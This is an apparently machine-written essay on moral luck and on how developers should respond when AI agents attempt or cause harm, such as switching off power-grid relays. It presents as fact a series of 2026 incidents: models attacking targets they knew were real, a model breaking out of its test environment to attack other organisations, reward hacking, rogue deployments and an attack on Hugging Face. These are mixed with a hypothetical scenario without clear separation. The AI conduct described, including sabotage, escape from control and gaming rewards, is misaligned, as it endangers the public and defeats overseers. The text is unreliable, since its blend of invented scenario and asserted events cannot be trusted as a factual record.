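The dispute over Pat and Jill is about what people deserve, so it applies to the two agents only if an AI agent can deserve something. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that machines cannot. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not have predicted this choice and the commanding officer did not make it, so Sparrow thought it unfair to hold them responsible. He thought the weapon could not be responsible either, because an agent can be responsible for a crime only if we could punish it, and we can punish only something that can suffer. He concluded that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons would be wrong.

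The ability to suffer seems more relevant to punishment than to blame, since we can blame a murderer who died before anyone caught him. A more plausible condition for blame is that the agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Baum and colleagues, writing about human control rather than blame, describe a test in which a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. When replays made it clear that the target was real, the research model left it alone but Mythos 5 kept attacking, so by this test only the research model was responding to that reason.

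But a change in behavior does not prove understanding, since a thermostat also responds to changes in temperature. To deserve blame, an agent would presumably have to understand why it matters that the people are real, and the replays cannot show whether either model did.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher accepts that robots are not suitable targets for retribution, but he worries that people may punish a scapegoat instead. After a serious harm, people look for someone to punish, and if a robot caused the harm and no human was enough at fault, nobody deserves the punishment they want to inflict. This danger depends on the outcome. In the north, few people would ask who had approved the agent's access. In the south, bereaved families would demand that someone be punished, and an engineer who had approved the access might take more blame than he deserved.

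### What remains of arguments from desert

Tiffany's formula for what a wrongdoer deserves is D = W × R, where W is wrongness and R is responsibility. If AI agents are not responsible at all, R is zero, so D is zero for both agents, however much the 40 deaths add to the wrongness of what the southern agent did. Moore's view has the same result, because he thinks harm increases blame only for someone who is already blameworthy. Objectivists and subjectivists would then agree that both agents deserve nothing.

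If an AI agent is partly responsible, the disagreement still matters, but less. If R is 0.1, the deaths would add a tenth as much to what the southern agent deserves as they would to what a fully responsible human deserves. A developer who is unsure whether its agent can deserve blame therefore has less reason to worry about outcome luck than a judge sentencing Pat does.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch made a careful case for punishing AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but ultimately rejected the idea. They were concerned with harms for which no human is criminally liable. They pointed out that courts already punish corporations, which have no feelings, by attributing employees' mental states to them. Punishing an AI system might deter the people who build or own such systems and express condemnation on behalf of victims. But they thought it would require radical changes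 to the law and could have serious drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

Condemnation on behalf of victims would favour a harsher response in the south, where there are victims. But the developer already has to shut down both agents for safety, and calling one shutdown a punishment would give the victims' families very little. Duff's reason for giving Pat a lighter sentence applies only if the agent can repent. An apology would be poor evidence of repentance, since a developer can train a model to write one.

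### Withdrawing or retraining the model

The case for an equal response is much stronger when it rests on what the agents will do next rather than on what they deserve. Both are copies of one model and sent the same command for the same recorded reasons. If only the password determined which command worked, the blackout is no further evidence about the model's dispositions.

Suppose 200 power companies use the model, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance every month of sending such a command. The command works on 90 days out of 91. The probability of at least one success within a year is

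**1 − (1 − 0.001 × 90/91)²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91**

The developer faces this risk whether it learned of the problem from the northern failure or the southern blackout. If it withdraws the model only after the blackout, it leaves the next region to depend on another late renewal.

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes between the individual user of an artificial agent and those who control many agents, such as designers and regulators. A person who faces one risky choice may reasonably be cautious. Thoma argues that someone who sets a policy for many similar choices should be neutral about risk in each one, because this will almost certainly give better results overall. She is writing about how to program agents, but the distinction matters here too, because the northern company is dealing with one agent that failed once, while the developer has 199 others to think about. Averages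 are less helpful when a single loss is too large for later successes to make up for, as a regional blackout may be.

Developers sometimes respond to a disposition before it has harmed anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview because the model had started to exploit its scoring. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding needless disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits. Losing three days of training costs much less than withdrawing a model from 200 customers, so the example doesn't show that a company would do the same when the cost is higher.

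Retraining will work better if the developer finds out where the behaviour came from. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. If the two power-company agents learned from similar exercises to pursue a target by any means, other models trained on those exercises may have the same fault. Penalising only the relay command might stop the model from using that command without changing the underlying habit, or might teach the model to hide the habit.

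### METR on risk that is low because models are limited

Incapacity protects people only until someone releases a better model, though it looks like the least alarming kind of failure because the agent in the table could not even write the command. METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, has twice cited limited capability as a reason to think that Anthropic's models posed little risk.

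METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's "limited capabilities". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the models Anthropic had in July 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was again low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

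Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report.

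If they are right, the risk is low because the models lack skill, much as someone might be safe because their attacker cannot aim. That is a good reason not to treat every failed command as an emergency, but we can infer little from it about what the models would do with more skill.

That skill is growing quickly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on largely software tasks, this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for the best public models. If switching off the relays without a valid password would take a skilled person 100 hours, public models would reach that level at that rate after log₂(100/27) ≈ 1.9 doublings, or about seven months. They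 would reach 1,000-hour tasks in about 19 months. Attacking a power grid may require knowledge that these tasks don't measure, so the real delay could be longer.

A developer that waits for a more skilled model to succeed may have only months between the first clumsy attempt and a competent one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of that risk.

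### Catastrophes that leave nobody to respond

The southern blackout would be terrible, but afterwards the developer could still withdraw the model and the government could still hold an inquiry. If an agent instead tried to disable its developer's means of shutting it down, a policy of withdrawing agents only after they succeed would be useless, because success would make withdrawal impossible. Anyone still able to keep records will have records only of failed attempts at the most extreme catastrophes, so a rule that counts only successes would give no warning of them.

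METR (2026) concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. A small one might be easy to shut down. Anthropic assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones in its risk report, and a similar division would make sense for failed attempts. If success could have been irreversible, the developer should respond to the failed attempt by taking every precaution it would have wished it had taken if the attempt had succeeded.

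This argument does not make the agent that failed more blameworthy. It also applies less strongly to the power company, because its region would eventually recover.

### Reasons for a milder response

Some failures justify a milder response. Suppose the northern company has a program that blocks 99% of commands to switch off several relays, and the other 199 companies install it too. The chance of at least one successful command in a year then falls from 91% to about 2%. The developer still has to correct the model, but the companies might reasonably keep using it for other work in the meantime. The calculation assumes that a blocked agent doesn't look for another way in, but Mythos 5 repeatedly did. The expired password doesn't justify a milder response, since it would have stopped very few commands.

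Intent can also be harder to establish after a failure. If the agents had written no reasoning, someone could suggest that the northern agent meant to switch the relays back on within seconds as part of a test. The southern agent's later conduct would show whether it had the same plan. This difficulty is a reason to investigate more carefully before drawing a conclusion, for example by replaying the run, but it doesn't make the northern command less serious once the evidence is clear.

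False alarms are a more practical worry. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search for incidents flagged 9.2 million records, but a review found nothing new as serious as the four cases the company already knew about. A company that treated every such flag as a thwarted catastrophe could not keep its systems running. Ignoring flags is also risky. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

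A temporary suspension can deal with much of this. Suppose taking the agent offline for a week would cost the northern company $5 million, and ignoring a genuine attempt would lead to an average loss of $500 million. Suspension is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the attempt was genuine. A permanent withdrawal costs more and should require better evidence. Neither threshold depends directly on whether the relays went off, although a blackout would settle some doubts about whether the command was genuine.

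### Investigation and disclosure

Investigators have the same questions about both agents, including why they sent the command and why the company had given them the power to send it. Investigators in the south must also explain how the fault spread, while those in the north must work out what would have happened, which may be harder because nothing broke.

Specialists disagree about whether alignment or security deserves more attention. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which they say treats the incidents of 2026 largely as an alignment crisis. A failed command can provide information about both alignment and security, but only if someone investigates it. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that tried to upload malicious software to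 a public repository. The details emerged only after the much larger intrusion at Hugging Face.

Outside investigators may find what a company has missed. In July 2026, METR set out the questions investigators should answer after an AI agent acts against human intent, the access they might need, and how they should share their findings. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August while collecting records to give METR for such an investigation. Its original search had missed the incident because it overlooked some runs with internet access.

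Other people also need to hear about the failure. The southern customers already know that something went wrong, but other companies using the same model would learn nothing from the northern failure unless someone told them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A failed attack outside a test is therefore valuable evidence, but the first American reporting laws would probably not require anyone to disclose it.

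The northern company could still reasonably say less to the public than the southern one. It should give other users and regulators the details they need to protect themselves, but it does not have to publish instructions for switching off the relays. The southern company owes its customers and the bereaved families a fuller explanation.

### Compensation

Compensation should depend on the outcome. Families in the south have lost relatives, and businesses there have lost weeks of income. People in the north were briefly in danger, and most will never know it. They may have a claim to better protection, and their company may recover the cost of checking its systems, but they have suffered no comparable loss. A subjectivist can accept this as easily as an objectivist, because compensating people for a loss is different from punishing whoever caused it.

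The agent has no money, so a human or a company has to pay. Thoma treats artificial agents that are not themselves responsible as "moral proxies" for humans, and says it is often unclear which humans they act for. The power company seems to owe the families compensation if the southern agent was its proxy, but the developer seems to owe it if the agent was the developer's proxy. Thoma sees something unfair in holding users responsible for choices they could not control and that make sense only from the designer's point of view. But the power company did control whether an agent could reach every relay.

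Baum and colleagues think the person who deploys an agent must answer for it because she could have taken precautions earlier. They separate failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility may lie somewhere different for each. In the south, the company might have written a vague rule, or a good rule might have become a faulty setting in the software. The agent might have broken a rule it had correctly received, which seems closest to what happened. Someone might also have ignored earlier warnings in the agent's records. A court could use these distinctions to divide the cost between the company and the developer.

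Luck is easier to even out among those who pay than among victims. If all 200 companies took the same risk and the blackout did $10 billion of damage, a shared fund could charge each of them $50 million. The families would still receive the same amount, and the northern company would pay for the risk it took instead of avoiding payment because its password had expired.

### The developer who was lucky

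The same questions apply to the people who created the risk, and nobody doubts that they can be blamed. Suppose two developers each skip a test that would have revealed their agent's willingness to switch off relays. The first developer's agent fails because its password has expired, and the second's causes a blackout. The developers are in the position of Nagel's two drivers. Moore would blame the second developer more and Kadish would blame both equally, but neither would excuse the first.

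Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but that this was "partly a matter of luck". He wants stricter requirements for reporting near misses as well as incidents. Anthropic's own account gives his claim some support, since the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several.

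Developers can also blame a convenient cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. The company had told Congress that its incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The set-up gave the models access they should not have had, which explains how an agent could attack someone but not why it did.

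A regulator that waits for harm will also give some developers too little reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. It prevents an average loss of $100 million, so the developer should take it. But a developer with $2 billion in assets cannot pay more than that, so a penalty that applies only after the disaster costs it at most $20 million on average, which is less than the price of the precaution. The regulator can correct this by acting when it discovers the missing test, even if the agent has not yet sent a command.

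The testers behind the two Mythos 5 attacks also had unequal luck, because the package reached outside systems, while the maintainer refused the code from AISI's test. If AISI's precautions were inadequate, his refusal did not make them adequate. He had never agreed to take part in the test, and AISI had no right to rely on him to refuse the code.
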